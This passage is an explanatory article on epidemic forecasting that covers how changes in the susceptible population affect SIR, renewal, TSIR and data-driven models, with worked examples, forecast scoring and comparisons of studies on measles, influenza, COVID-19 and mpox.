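# Data-driven and compartmental models for epidemic forecasting when population immunity changes

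## Why does an epidemic forecast depend on who is still susceptible?

Epidemic forecasting estimates how many infections, hospital admissions or deaths an infectious disease will cause in the coming weeks or months. Health agencies use these forecasts to allocate staff and supplies and to advise the public. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run an influenza forecasting challenge every season since 2013–14 except 2020–21, when little influenza circulated. Its *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) covers the latest round. The COVID-19 pandemic prompted similar projects in the United States and Europe.

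An epidemic grows when infectious people pass the disease to people who can still catch it. Many infections leave people immune after they recover, at least for a time, so each new case leaves fewer people who can be infected later. The share of a population that can still catch the infection is the susceptible fraction, S. If two places have the same disease and the same number of cases this week, cases can rise in the place where S is high and fall in the place where it is low. Health agencies rarely measure S and instead count cases, admissions and deaths, which reflect infections that have already happened.

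### The SIR model

The usual mathematical description of this process is about a century old. Zelner, Riou and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for uncertainty during a pandemic*, trace it to Ronald Ross's work on malaria around 1910. Ross described infections as "dependent happenings", events whose frequency depends on how many people they have already affected. In 1927 W. O. Kermack and A. G. McKendrick turned the idea into equations, and a simplified version of their model, the SIR model, is still the basis of many models in use. It sorts everyone into three compartments: susceptible (S), infectious (I) and recovered (R). The letters stand for shares of the population, so S + I + R = 1. Three equations give the daily change in each share:

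dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

The transmission rate β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everybody were susceptible. Infectious people recover at rate γ, so the average infectious period is 1/γ days. New infections occur at rate βSI. This assumes that the population mixes evenly, so that an infectious person's contacts are susceptible in the same proportion as the whole population.

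One infectious person therefore infects βS people a day for 1/γ days, or βS/γ people in all. When everyone is susceptible, S is 1 and the total is β/γ, the basic reproduction number R0. At any later time the total is the effective reproduction number:

Re = R0 × S

The growth rate follows from the second equation. Taking γI out of both terms on the right gives dI/dt = γ(R0·S − 1)I, so the number of infectious people changes at a daily rate of

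γ(R0·S − 1)

The epidemic stops growing when R0·S equals 1, which happens when S has fallen to 1/R0. The immune share at that point, 1 − 1/R0, is the herd immunity threshold. If some people are much more likely than others to catch the infection, Re can reach 1 sooner. Zelner and colleagues warn that R0 and Re are estimates modellers derive from surveillance data, so flaws in the data carry over to them.

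### An epidemic with R0 = 2.5

Suppose R0 is 2.5 and the infectious period is five days, so γ is 0.2 per day and β is 0.5 per day. Nobody is immune at the start, and neither behaviour nor the pathogen changes.

| Share who have caught it | S | Re | Daily growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost none | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.30 | 2.3 days |
| 10% | 0.9 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2.8 days |
| 30% | 0.7 | 1.75 | 0.15 | 4.6 days |
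| 60% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | none |
| 89% (the end) | 0.11 | 0.27 | −0.15 | halves in 4.7 days |

The disease is as contagious in the last row as in the first; only S has changed. In the second row, about 6% of the population are infectious. A forecaster who assumed the growth rate would stay at 0.25 for another week would expect 33% to be infectious by the end of it, but in the model the share never rises above 23%.

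The number of new infections per day, which surveillance tries to track, peaks even earlier. It is proportional to S as well as to I, so it begins to fall while the number of infectious people is still rising. In this example, it peaks when about 40% of the population have caught the disease, 20 percentage points below the threshold.

Infections continue long after the threshold. At the moment when S reaches 0.4, 23% of the population are infectious. Each of them still infects about one other person, and those people infect others in turn. Every new infection lowers S further, so each round of transmission is smaller than the one before, but it takes many rounds to exhaust so large a group. Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental bound on epidemic overshoot in the SIR model*, call the share infected after the peak the overshoot. They derive it from the final size relation,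 which links R0 to the susceptible fraction left at the end, S∞:

S∞ = e^(R0(S∞ − 1))

For R0 = 2.5 the solution is S∞ = 0.107, so about 89% of the population catch the disease, 60% before the threshold and 29% after it. The 29% infected after the threshold, called the overshoot, is close to the maximum. Nguyen and colleagues proved that overshoot in the SIR model cannot exceed 29.8% of the population, which it reaches at R0 = 2.15. With a much higher R0, the epidemic infects most people before the peak and leaves fewer to infect afterwards.

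Nguyen and colleagues also compared the formula with the first COVID-19 wave in Manaus, Brazil, in 2020, where the authorities did little to slow the virus. They took R0 to be 2.3, which gives a predicted overshoot of about 29%. Antibody surveys suggested that 36% of residents had been infected when Re first reached 1 and 66% by mid-August, an overshoot of 30%. However, an R0 of 2.3 also implies that 57% would be infected when Re reached 1 and 86% by the end of the wave. The close match in overshoot is less impressive because both of these predictions were about 20 points too high, and the errors cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Uneven susceptibility or precautions that reduced contact could have brought Re down to 1 early. Nguyen and colleagues call their analysis crude because it rests on strong assumptions about the lack of control measures, the date when the wave ended and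 the correction for fading antibodies.

### What raises and lowers S

In the basic model S can only fall. Real populations also gain susceptible people, and textbook versions of the model, such as the one in VBD Hub's *Epidemiological dynamics*, add vaccination, births and deaths. With waning immunity included as well, the first equation becomes:

dS/dt = μ(1 − S) − βSI − νS + ωR

Here μ is the birth rate, assumed equal to the death rate, ν is the rate at which susceptible people receive a fully protective vaccine, and ω is the rate at which recovered people lose their immunity. Of the processes in the equation, only infection produces cases, and surveillance detects only some infections. If health services record one infection in four, infections have lowered S by four times the number of recorded cases.

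The other processes are not immediately visible in case counts, though some appear in other records. Vaccination registers record how many people received a dose, and birth registers record how many newborns joined the susceptible population, but no register records waning immunity. Zelner and colleagues note that for measles, which leaves lasting immunity, modellers can reconstruct S from births and past cases. If childhood vaccination falls, unprotected children accumulate each year while cases stay low.

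The speed of these changes varies widely. In the worked example, S is 0.107 after the epidemic. If births and deaths each run at 1% a year, births alone would take about 40 years to bring S back to the threshold of 0.4. For a disease with an R0 of 15, in the range usually given for measles, the threshold is only 0.067, and births would raise S from near zero to that level in about seven years.

Waning immunity can do the same in months. CDC's *Scenario Modeling Methods* describes the agency's current COVID-19 model, in which people are completely protected against reinfection with the same variant just after an infection or vaccination. Protection falls to 70% after about 188 days and continues to decline towards 40%. The model counts people with partial protection as partly susceptible, so someone with 70% protection adds 0.3 of a person to the susceptible pool. If we apply these figures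 to the example population and assume that all infections happened at the same time, the effective value of S after 188 days is 0.37 and Re is 0.94, just under the threshold. When protection has fallen to 40%, Re is 1.6 and a new epidemic can start, even though nothing in the case reports has changed in the meantime.

A variant that escapes existing immunity raises susceptibility faster than waning does, because it lowers everyone's protection at once. CDC's example is a variant with 20% immune escape, which cuts protection from 100% to 80% in the recently immune and from 40% to 32% in those whose immunity has waned. If this variant reached the example population straight after the epidemic, it would raise Re only from 0.27 to 0.71 and would die out. If it arrived 188 days later, when people had lost more of their immunity, Re would be about 1.25 and the variant could cause a wave.

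### Two families of model

Forecasters deal with this hidden quantity in two main ways. One is to use a compartmental, or mechanistic, model, which keeps S as an explicit variable. The SIR model is the simplest example. A forecaster chooses β, γ and a starting value of S so that the model reproduces the cases so far, then runs the equations forward. Each simulated infection lowers S, so the simulated epidemic slows and then declines without further input. CDC's COVID-19 model works this way, with separate compartments for age groups, vaccination status, variants and levels of immunity.

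A data-driven model contains no transmission equations and learns patterns from past data. A simple one is an autoregression, which predicts next week's cases as a weighted sum of recent weeks' cases:

cases next week = a + b₁ × (cases this week) + b₂ × (cases last week)

A computer chooses a, b₁ and b₂ to minimize errors on past data. Neural networks replace the weighted sum with a far more flexible function and can take in other data, such as internet searches or mobility records. The formula does not include S, so any information about immunity has to come from the shape of the case curve or an additional input.

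The boundary between data-driven and mechanistic models is blurred. *Machine learning for data-centric epidemic forecasting* (Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues, 2024) puts hybrid models, which combine the two approaches, in their own category. *Forecasting models*, from the NFIDD training course on outbreak forecasting, places models on a spectrum instead. Its exercise simulates an outbreak and forecasts it with variants of the renewal model, a semi-mechanistic model that calculates new infections from recent ones and a reproduction number. In one variant, the reproduction number drifts at random from its latest value. This variant systematically forecast too many cases as susceptible people ran out. A second variant multiplies R0, the reproduction number when everyone is susceptible, by the fraction of people still susceptible. It predicted the downturn very well, although its forecasts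 were still somewhat high.

According to the NFIDD course material, the exercise favours the second variant because its designers knew why the outbreak would start to decline. They also supplied a rough population size. The material suggests that a more statistical version might be preferable without one. In a real epidemic, growth can also slow because people reduce their contacts, which lowers β but not S. A model that attributes that slowdown to immunity will miss the rebound when contacts resume.

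### Forecasts and scenario projections

Modellers cannot know some changes in S in advance, such as those caused by a new variant. This is one reason they produce both forecasts and scenario projections. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) defines a forecast as an unconditional prediction of what will happen, so its probabilities should already include the chance of a new variant or a change in behaviour. A scenario projection describes what would happen if certain conditions held, and usually leaves open how likely those conditions are. According to Runge and colleagues, a set of scenarios that covers the main uncertainties becomes a forecast once each scenario has a probability attached.

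CDC's outlook for the winter of 2025–26 shows how scenarios work and how immunity can make their projections wrong. In August 2025 the agency projected COVID-19 hospital admissions with and without the emergence of a variant with moderate immune escape. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports that the median projected peak date was 10 January 2026, about a week after the actual peak. The outlook had anticipated a peak similar to or higher than the previous winter's 4.2 weekly admissions per 100,000 people, but the actual peak was 2.0. No variant with strong immune escape took over, but that cannot fully explain the error, because one scenario already assumed that no immune-escape variant would emerge.

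CDC suggests that one reason is that the summer wave had already immunised many people. That wave peaked in early September, after the agency had published its projections, at 2.6 per 100,000, which was higher than the winter peak. CDC also lists milder variants, mixed immunity from repeated infections and vaccinations, and a decline in testing or reporting. The admission data alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

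### How forecasters keep score

A forecast's horizon is the time between the date it is issued and the date it describes. Longer horizons make forecasting harder, partly because S has more time to change in unforeseen ways. Zelner and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, after a series of failures, most people had given up on forecasting COVID-19 incidence more than a few weeks ahead.

Forecasters judge whether a method is useful by comparing it with a last-value baseline, which repeats the latest observation at every horizon. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a US platform for comparing forecasts, uses a version whose median is the most recent value and whose intervals are based on the size of its recent errors. This baseline is harder to beat than it sounds. In *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, a comparison of statistical models across US hospital regions,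 the best models reduced the average error score by only about 20% relative to a last-value baseline, and the gain shrank to about 10% at the longest horizon.

The error score in that comparison was the weighted interval score (WIS), which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out for forecasts that consist of a median and several prediction intervals. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the interval score is the width u − l, plus a penalty of 2/α for every unit by which the outcome falls outside. The WIS combines K such intervals with the distance between the median m and the outcome y:

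WIS = [½·|y − m| + the sum of (α/2) × (interval score) over all K intervals] ÷ (K + ½)

A lower weighted interval score (WIS) is better. If a forecast gives only a median, the WIS is the absolute error. The score is also proper, meaning forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

Suppose a hospital network admitted 74 patients two weeks ago and 100 last week, but admissions fell to 90 this week as the epidemic began to decline. Four forecasts each gave a median and one 80% interval, so α is 0.2 and the penalty is 10 points for each admission by which the actual count falls outside the interval.

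| Forecast | Median | 80% interval | WIS | WIS ÷ baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-value baseline | 100 | 80–120 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Recent growth continues | 135 | 120–150 | 37.0 | 6.2 |
| Slight fall, narrow interval | 95 | 80–110 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Slight fall, wide interval | 95 | 40–150 | 9.0 | 1.5 |

For the second row, the median's error is 45, and half of that is 22.5. The interval score is the width of 30 plus 10 × 30 for the miss, or 330, and a tenth of that is 33. The two parts add up to 55.5, and dividing by 1.5 gives 37. The last row has the same median as the row above it but does worse than the baseline because its interval is too wide.

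Different scores can rank the same forecasts differently, mainly when the outcome is far from the forecasts. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts when the outcome is 190 cases, one centred on 60 with a wide spread and one centred on 80 with a narrower spread. The first gets the better logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the exact outcome. The second gets the better WIS (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better) because it was closer, and Bracher and colleagues argue that closeness matters more to someone planning hospital beds.

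CDC divides each FluSight model's weighted interval score by that of a baseline that carries forward the previous week's admissions, so a model with a value below 1 beats the baseline. Of the 39 models with enough submissions to evaluate in 2025–26, 12 beat it in every jurisdiction. These included the FluSight ensemble, the combined forecast that CDC uses in its public communication, which ranked seventh overall. Performance fell when the trend was changing quickly. National admissions peaked in the week ending 27 December 2025, and the ensemble's 50% and 95% intervals missed both the rise in late December and the fall in mid-January.

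## Can a model that sees only past cases learn that susceptible people are running out?

The simplest data-driven forecast cannot predict a peak. A first-order autoregression multiplies the latest count by a fixed number b:

cases next week = b × cases this week

In the hospital example, admissions rose from 74 to 100, so fitting this model to those two weeks gives b = 1.35. If each forecast becomes the input for the next, the model predicts 135, 182 and then 246 admissions, and about 2,000 after ten weeks. The forecast n weeks ahead is bⁿ times the latest count, so it grows without limit whenever b is above 1. Adding a constant term does not help, because the forecasts still move in only one direction. The model predicts a decline only after the forecaster refits it to data in which cases are already falling.

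An autoregression that uses two weeks of data can forecast a peak. With a weight of 1.6 on this week and −0.8 on last week, a rise in admissions from 74 to 100 leads to forecasts of 101, 81 and 49 for the next three weeks. But the timing of that peak doesn't depend on the size of the epidemic. If admissions had risen from 740 to 1,000, every forecast would be ten times larger and the peak would come in the same week, even though the larger epidemic would have infected far more of the susceptible population.

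Forecasters can also use past epidemics to predict the peak. In *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework*, Brooks, Farrow and colleagues (2015) made candidate curves from the smoothed curves of past US influenza seasons by shifting the peak week, rescaling the height and changing the pace by up to 25%. They then gave most weight to the candidates that best matched the current season so far. Every candidate rises and falls, so the forecast always contains a peak. The method assumes that the current season resembles a past one, and Brooks and colleagues left out the 2009–10 pandemic season because it did not resemble the others.

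### The renewal model and its overshoot

The renewal model keeps more of the biology. With R(t) as the effective reproduction number, its equation for today's infections is

I(t) = R(t) × [g₁ I(t−1) + g₂ I(t−2) + g₃ I(t−3) + …]

The weights g add up to 1 and describe how long it takes one person to infect another. The weight g₃ is the share of onward infections that happen three days after the first person caught the disease. If every transmission took exactly one week, the model would reduce to the autoregression above, with R in place of b. A constant R above 1 gives exponential growth whatever the weights are. *An epidemiological model with waning immunity and reinfection* (2025) explains that the equation is linear because it holds the number of susceptible people fixed, so it is valid only while depletion is negligible.

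A forecaster can estimate R up to today from case data, and that estimate already reflects the depletion of susceptible people so far. The forecast also needs future values of R. If the forecaster holds R at its latest value, the forecast leaves out the further depletion that the predicted infections would cause.

NFIDD's *Forecasting concepts* examines a forecast from a model in which R drifts randomly, made on day 71 of a simulated outbreak for the next 28 days. The forecast is reasonable for about a week and then runs far too high. The forecast R stays level on average, with a widening spread, but when the exercise refits the model with the later data, the estimated R falls steadily through the forecast period.

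Forecasts of real epidemics have also held parameters constant. The renewal model in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* held R constant after the forecast date in its real-time forecasts from 2020. *Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models* (2026) estimates separate susceptibility parameters for each age group but fixes them at their latest values during the forecast, so its forecasts do not capture structural changes in transmission.

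### Adding a susceptible term

The repair is to apply the SIR relation Re = R0 × S at every step of the forecast. If N is the population size and S(t−1) is now the number of susceptible people, this becomes

R(t) = R0 × S(t−1) / N

In the NFIDD exercise, the version with the susceptible term had an average error of 7.0 over 14-day forecasts, against 14.3 for the randomly drifting R and 12.7 for a third version that carried the recent trend in R forward and let it fade. The error measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome; lower is better. The differences are smaller on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to the peak. On that scale, the version with the susceptible term scored 0.21 and the other two each scored 0.27.

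The susceptible term depends on the population size, N, which the case curve may not reveal. The designers gave the model a prior for N centered on about 10,000, with a standard deviation of 2,000. After the model was fitted to 41 days of cases, its estimate was 9,927, with a standard deviation of 2,026. The early cases had added almost no information about N, so the forecast of the downturn depended on the designers' prior.

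*Model definition*, the documentation for the renewal model in the EpiNow2 forecasting package, includes an optional correction for depletion that also needs a population size. By default it applies only to the forecast period. The formula is

I(t) = S(t) × (1 − e^(−R(t)λ(t)/S(t)))

where λ(t) is the weighted sum of recent infections. This prevents the model from infecting more people than remain. As documented, it works mainly as a ceiling: if R(t)λ(t) equals 10% of the remaining susceptible people, the formula reduces new infections by only about 5%. Multiplying by S/N has a much larger effect once many people are immune.

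Even a correct population size is not enough if some people have many more contacts than others. The most connected people tend to catch the disease first, so transmission slows faster than you would expect from the total number of infections. Green, Overton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forecasting of infectious disease epidemics in sexual networks using attenuated renewal processes*, using simulated epidemics and the 2022 mpox outbreaks among men who have sex with men in five cities. All their renewal models included the term for the share of the population not yet infected, and one version also made R decline along an S-shaped curve over time. The table gives the mean CRPS for the fourth week of the forecast.

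| Model | Simulated, equal contacts | Simulated, unequal contacts | London | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk in log cases | 429 | 116 | 66 | 303 |
| Renewal with susceptible term | 86 | 370 | 381 | 1,220 |
| The same, with R also declining over time | 400 | 62 | 28 | 180 |

Scores are comparable only within a column. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the plain susceptible term scored best by far. With unequal contacts, it predicted too many cases and did worse than a random walk with no transmission equation. The version with the extra decline had the best (lowest) score in all five cities. Green and colleagues caution that behaviour change and vaccination could also have slowed the real outbreaks, so this result does not show that depletion was the cause. *Emergence of the reproduction matrix in epidemic forecasting* reports that a renewal model that treats the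 population as uniform overshoots in the same way, and that one with separate groups gives more accurate projections.

### Learning the slowdown from earlier waves

Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, found a way to add depletion without a population size. They started from a result of the SIR equations: S equals its starting value times e^(−β × accumulated I). They then multiplied an ordinary statistical forecast by a similar term:

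adjusted forecast = forecast × e^(−θ × sum of forecast values so far)

A larger θ gives a stronger slowdown. Gibson and colleagues chose the θ that would have minimised the errors of past forecasts. In their simulation of an epidemic with two waves, θ stayed at zero, leaving the forecasts unadjusted, until the first wave began to slow. By day 140 it had reached 1.01, and the adjusted model followed the second wave more closely.

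In a retrospective test on three statistical models of US hospital admissions, the method reduced the mean absolute error by 8–13% for COVID-19 and 18–23% for influenza, with larger gains around the peaks. It cut the error of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble by 5% overall and by 10% before and during peaks. The gains came mostly at longer horizons; for COVID-19 forecasts one week ahead, the method made one of the three models 2% worse.

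Gibson and colleagues describe θ as a constrained correction for overprediction, which can have several causes. θ does not measure S. The sum restarts at every forecast date, so infections before that date affect the forecast only through θ and the underlying statistical model. A model needs a long record with many epidemics to learn depletion from the case history itself, and such a record exists for measles.

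### TSIR: counting the susceptible in measles data

Before vaccination, nearly every child caught measles and then stayed immune. Finkenstädt and Grenfell (2000), in *Time series modelling of childhood diseases*, used a discrete-time model of measles that became known as TSIR, for time-series SIR. Each step is two weeks, roughly the time from one infection to the next:

I(t+1) = β(t+1) × S(t) × I(t)^α

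S(t+1) = S(t) + B(t+1) − I(t+1)

I, S and B are the numbers of infections, susceptible people and births. The transmission rate β takes 26 values that repeat each year, mainly to represent school terms and holidays. The exponent α, usually about 0.97 or 0.98, allows for uneven mixing. The second equation adds births to the susceptible population and subtracts infections. If a city has 2,000 births and 500 infections in two weeks, it gains 1,500 susceptible people. With 8,000 infections, it loses 6,000.

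The *tsiR* software package (Becker and Grenfell, 2017) reconstructs S, the number of susceptible people, from births and past cases. Over 10 to 20 years, total infections should roughly equal total births, so if a city records a million births and 500,000 measles cases, the reporting rate is about 50%. Suppose the running totals at some date are 400,000 births and 190,000 cases. The cases represent 380,000 infections, so there are 20,000 more susceptible people than at the start of the record. Regressing one running total on the other gives these deviations for every date. The modeller then tries different values for the average number of susceptible people and keeps the one that best fits the data. Analysts of British measles sometimes fix this average at 3.5% of the population.

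The equations can reproduce measles epidemics over long periods. *Measles*, a teaching handout by Bjørnstad (2005), reports that a fitted model followed the record for more than 20 years, about 500 generations of infection, starting from the conditions of January 1944. The modellers had estimated the parameters from the same record and adjusted the starting conditions slightly, so this tested the model's structure and was not a forecast. *A Simple Model for Complex Dynamical Transitions in Epidemics*, by Earn, Rohani and colleagues (2000), showed that changes in birth and vaccination rates, which alter the supply of susceptible people, could explain why measles moved between regular and irregular cycles.

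### How depletion becomes a negative weight

Lau, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing and linking machine learning and semi-mechanistic models*, asked whether a regression on past cases could do the same job without calculating S. Their derivation starts from the logarithm of the first TSIR equation:

log I(t+1) = log β(t+1) + α log I(t) + log S(t)

Only the last term is unobserved. If the susceptible pool is empty at the start of the record, S is total births so far minus total infections so far. Call these totals B* and C*:

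S = B* − C* = B* × (1 − C*/B*)

log S = log B* + log(1 − C*/B*)

For a small number x, log(1 − x) is close to −x. Replacing the last term in this way gives

log I(t+1) ≈ log β(t+1) + α log I(t) + log B* − C*/B*

The running total of past infections, with a weight of −1/B*, has replaced the unobserved S. Each past infection slightly lowers the forecast, as it should if it removed a susceptible person. A linear regression with enough past cases among its inputs could learn this pattern, with a positive weight on the latest count and negative weights on the earlier ones.

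The approximation works only when C*/B* is small. The epidemic with an R0 of 2.5 from the previous section gives a simple test. Everyone was susceptible at the start and there were no births, so C*/B* is the share of people who have caught the disease. The true Re is 2.5 × (1 − share), and the approximate one is 2.5 × e^(−share). The last column uses a weight of −1.53 instead of −1 in the exponent, which makes the formula exact when 60% of people have caught the disease.

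| Share who have caught it | True Re | Re with weight −1 | Re with weight −1.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.25 | 2.26 | 2.15 |
| 30% | 1.75 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| 60% | 1.00 | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| 89% | 0.27 | 1.02 | 0.64 |

At 10% depletion, the approximation is almost exact. At 60%, the true epidemic has reached its peak, but the approximate one is still growing by 37% per generation. It would not peak until 92% had caught the disease, and with an R0 above 2.72 it would never peak. A regression can estimate a steeper weight, such as −1.53, but no single fixed weight fits the whole curve, and this one makes Re too low early in the epidemic and too high at the end.

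Measles seems to be a bad case for the derivation. TSIR assumes that infections and births balance in the long run, so C*/B* approaches 1. If it is 0.9, the true logarithm is −2.3 and the approximation gives −0.9. However, an expansion around the average number of susceptible people, S̄, leads to a similar formula with a more suitable condition:

log S ≈ log S̄ + (S − S̄)/S̄

Each past infection again gets a negative weight, now −1/S̄. The approximation is accurate if S stays fairly close to its average. When S is 20% above average, the exact change in the logarithm is 0.18 and the approximation gives 0.20. When S is 60% below average, the exact change is −0.92 and the approximation gives −0.60. A linear regression is therefore more likely to work for an endemic disease that keeps S within a narrow range than for a new disease that infects most of the population in a single wave.

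Another difference is that the derivation adds up past infections, whereas Lau and colleagues' regression uses the logarithms of past cases. A two-week period with 1,000 cases removes a hundred times as many susceptible people as one with 10 cases, but its logarithm is only three times as large. Lau and colleagues describe the link between the two models as heuristic and do not claim equivalence.

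### The measles comparison

Their regression predicted the logarithm of cases k biweeks ahead, where a biweek is a two-week period:

log I(t+k) = η + ψ₁ log I(t) + ψ₂ log I(t−1) + … + ψ₁₃₀ log I(t−129) + γ log(average births)

The 130 past values, or lags, cover five years. Lau and colleagues fitted a separate model for each k up to 52, which is two years ahead, and also fitted a version without births. Ordinary regression would fit noise with so many inputs, so they used LASSO, which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights and so sets many weights to exactly zero. They chose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, testing each candidate on data left out of the fit.

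The main comparison used eight English cities: London, Liverpool, Birmingham, Manchester, Nottingham, Bristol, Leeds and Sheffield. Each had more than 300,000 people, roughly the size at which measles persists without being reintroduced.

| Setting | LASSO training data | Forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| England before vaccination | eight cities, 1944–51 | London up to 1964, 1–52 biweeks ahead | similar accuracy; both decline from about 8 biweeks |
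| The same, one city | London only | London | TSIR clearly better |
| Shift in the epidemic cycle | 1944–46 | London | LASSO finds the 1950 shift with or without births |
| US cities before vaccination | seven cities, 1932–40 | New York up to 1945, 1–8 biweeks ahead | LASSO appears better on size and trend |
| England with vaccination | eight cities, 1970–80 | London, 1985–94, 1–8 biweeks ahead | both struggle beyond 4 biweeks |

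The weights learned from the English data resemble those implied by TSIR. The weight on the latest count was slightly below 1, close to α. Most of the non-zero weights on the other counts from the previous year were negative, as expected if susceptible people were being depleted. The weights two and three years back were positive, which fits a seasonal pattern. The weight one year back was not positive, possibly because the effects of seasonality and depletion cancelled out.

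The LASSO failed with London alone because it had too few observations. The years 1944–51 contain 208 biweeks, and each training example needs 130 of them as inputs. London therefore supplies at most 78 examples for 130 weights, while eight cities supply at most 624. TSIR can work with one city because its equations already specify how past infections and births affect the number of susceptible people, whereas the LASSO had to learn this relationship from the data.

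The 1950 result is the most striking because a fall in births caused the shift in London's measles cycle. During the baby boom of the late 1940s, enough children were born to sustain an epidemic every year. When births fell, the susceptible population took longer to recover, and epidemics came every two years. Lau and colleagues trained the LASSO only on 1944–46, when the cycle was annual, and its later forecasts still showed the shift at the right time. Removing the birth data made little difference. Lau and colleagues suggest that past cases already reflect the effect of births on the susceptible population.

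But the LASSO did not predict the 1950 shift from 1946, because each forecast used the cases observed up to k biweeks before its target date. A short-range forecast can reproduce a two-year cycle partly because its inputs already follow one. Three years of data also contain only 78 biweeks per city, so this version almost certainly did not use the same 130 lags as the main model.

*Deep neural networks for endemic measles dynamics* (Madden, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, points to the same limit. A neural network trained on data from before 1948 reproduced the change of cycle up to four biweeks ahead but predicted outbreak size poorly, a common weakness of neural networks outside the range of their training data. In the main test, the network learned from 1,452 English and Welsh cities and towns in 1949–61 and forecast 1961–65. Its errors were lower than TSIR's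 overall, and TSIR matched it only one or two biweeks ahead in large cities. The network also received births, population sizes and cases in other places, so this did not test local case history alone. Madden and colleagues selected the network's settings using test error, which probably favoured it.

In the US cities, measles was less regular and mildly chaotic, meaning that small differences in starting conditions grew into large ones later. Lau and colleagues cautiously reported that the LASSO may predict both the size and direction of New York's outbreaks better than TSIR, with similar results in other major cities. They tested only short and medium forecast horizons.

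Vaccination, introduced in 1968, made measles epidemics in England smaller and highly irregular. Vaccination lowers the number of susceptible people (S) without producing cases, and the LASSO model had no vaccination input, so the same low case count could now occur when S was high or low.

### When past cases can stand in for S

The English measles data before vaccination suited a model that learns depletion from past cases because infection was the main source of immunity and the immunity lasted. The reporting rate was also stable enough for a count in 1945 to mean much the same as a count in 1950. If reporting had fallen from 50% to 25%, each recorded case would have represented four infections instead of two, and a weight learned at the earlier rate would have captured only half of the depletion. Births changed slowly enough for their effect to appear in the case curve before they altered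 the cycle completely.

The record must also be long enough to include several declines, and the model's lags must cover the time the susceptible population takes to recover, which was two years for London after 1950. During the first wave of a new disease, the data contain no declines yet. At that stage, Gibson and colleagues' θ remains at zero, and a regression can learn its weights only from a rising curve.

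Finally, the new epidemic must deplete the susceptible population about as much as earlier ones did. Suppose a forecaster sets the weight in the R0 = 2.5 example so that the model's Re is exact when 30% of people have caught the disease, because no earlier epidemic went further. At 60%, the model would still give an Re of about 1.2 and predict growth, although the epidemic would be at its peak.

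## Why do models trained on past epidemics fail when conditions change?

The regression in the last example was trained on epidemics that infected at most 30% of people, and its forecasts were wrong for a new epidemic that infected 60%. Statisticians call this distribution shift, which means that the conditions in which a model makes forecasts differ from those in its training data. *Bridging Physics-based and Data-driven modeling for Learning Dynamical Systems* (Wang, Maddix and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes shifts in the data from shifts in the parameters.

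A model can fail when the data leave the range seen in training. A network trained on influenza seasons in which a region never admitted more than 500 patients a week has no examples of what happens when admissions reach 900. A model can also fail when the parameters of the epidemic change. Social distancing, for example, lowers the transmission rate β. Case counts may then stay within their usual range, but the same recent counts no longer lead to the same later counts. Wang and colleagues call a forecast interpolation if the test values lie inside the training range and extrapolation if they do not. They apply this definition to data and parameters separately, so a forecast can interpolate in one and extrapolate in the other.

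### When S changes out of sight

Vaccination and waning immunity can change S while recent case counts still look like those from past epidemics. Suppose a town's past epidemics came from a strain with an R0 of 2.5 and began when half the population was susceptible, so Re started at 1.25. A vaccination campaign then leaves a quarter of the population susceptible, and a new strain with an R0 of 5 arrives. Re again starts at 1.25, so with a five-day infectious period, cases at first double every 14 days, as they did in the old epidemics.

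In the SIR model, an epidemic that starts with an Re of 1.25 infects about 37% of susceptible people. About half the town was susceptible in the old epidemics, so 19% of the town was infected. In the new one only about a quarter is susceptible, so 9% will be. A model trained on the old epidemics that receives only case counts will forecast a peak about twice as high as the real one, because no method could tell the epidemics apart from their early case counts alone.

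A long record can sometimes reveal a variable that was not measured. Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe delay embedding, which combines the current value of a series with enough past values to reconstruct the full state of the system. This helps explain why a regression on five years of measles counts could work without S as an input. But the standard theory assumes that the rules linking one state to the next stay fixed, and a vaccination campaign changes S from outside the system.

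In *EpiEvolve*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that forecasts whether COVID-19 hospital admissions in each US state will rise, fall or stay stable. In June 2022, Florida's last five weekly trends were stable, stable, moderately decreasing, stable and stable. The Omicron subvariant BA.5, which evades antibodies better than its predecessors, had begun to spread a week earlier. The model forecast a stable trend even though its input included a text description of BA.5, and admissions rose. The model was Qwen3-14B, a general language model released in 2025, but Lu and colleagues had fine-tuned it for this task using only data up to May 2021, before Omicron existed.

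Su, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting* that many simple combinations of neural networks and compartmental equations also fail when immunity is unobserved and transmission keeps changing.

### Six networks against two compartmental models

Wang and colleagues ran an early comparison using COVID-19 data from the 50 US states from 14 April to 12 September 2020. They forecast cumulative infections, removals (mostly recoveries) and deaths seven days ahead, in three separate weeks.

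The six networks were a fully connected network, a recurrent network (Seq2Seq), a transformer, a neural ODE (which learns a rate of change), and two graph networks (GCN and GAT), which pass information between related locations. The compartmental models were SuEIR, which adds exposed and unreported people to the SIR model, and ST-SuEIR, Wang and colleagues' extension of it. ST-SuEIR lets infection spread between neighbouring states and allows the transmission rate to change over time.

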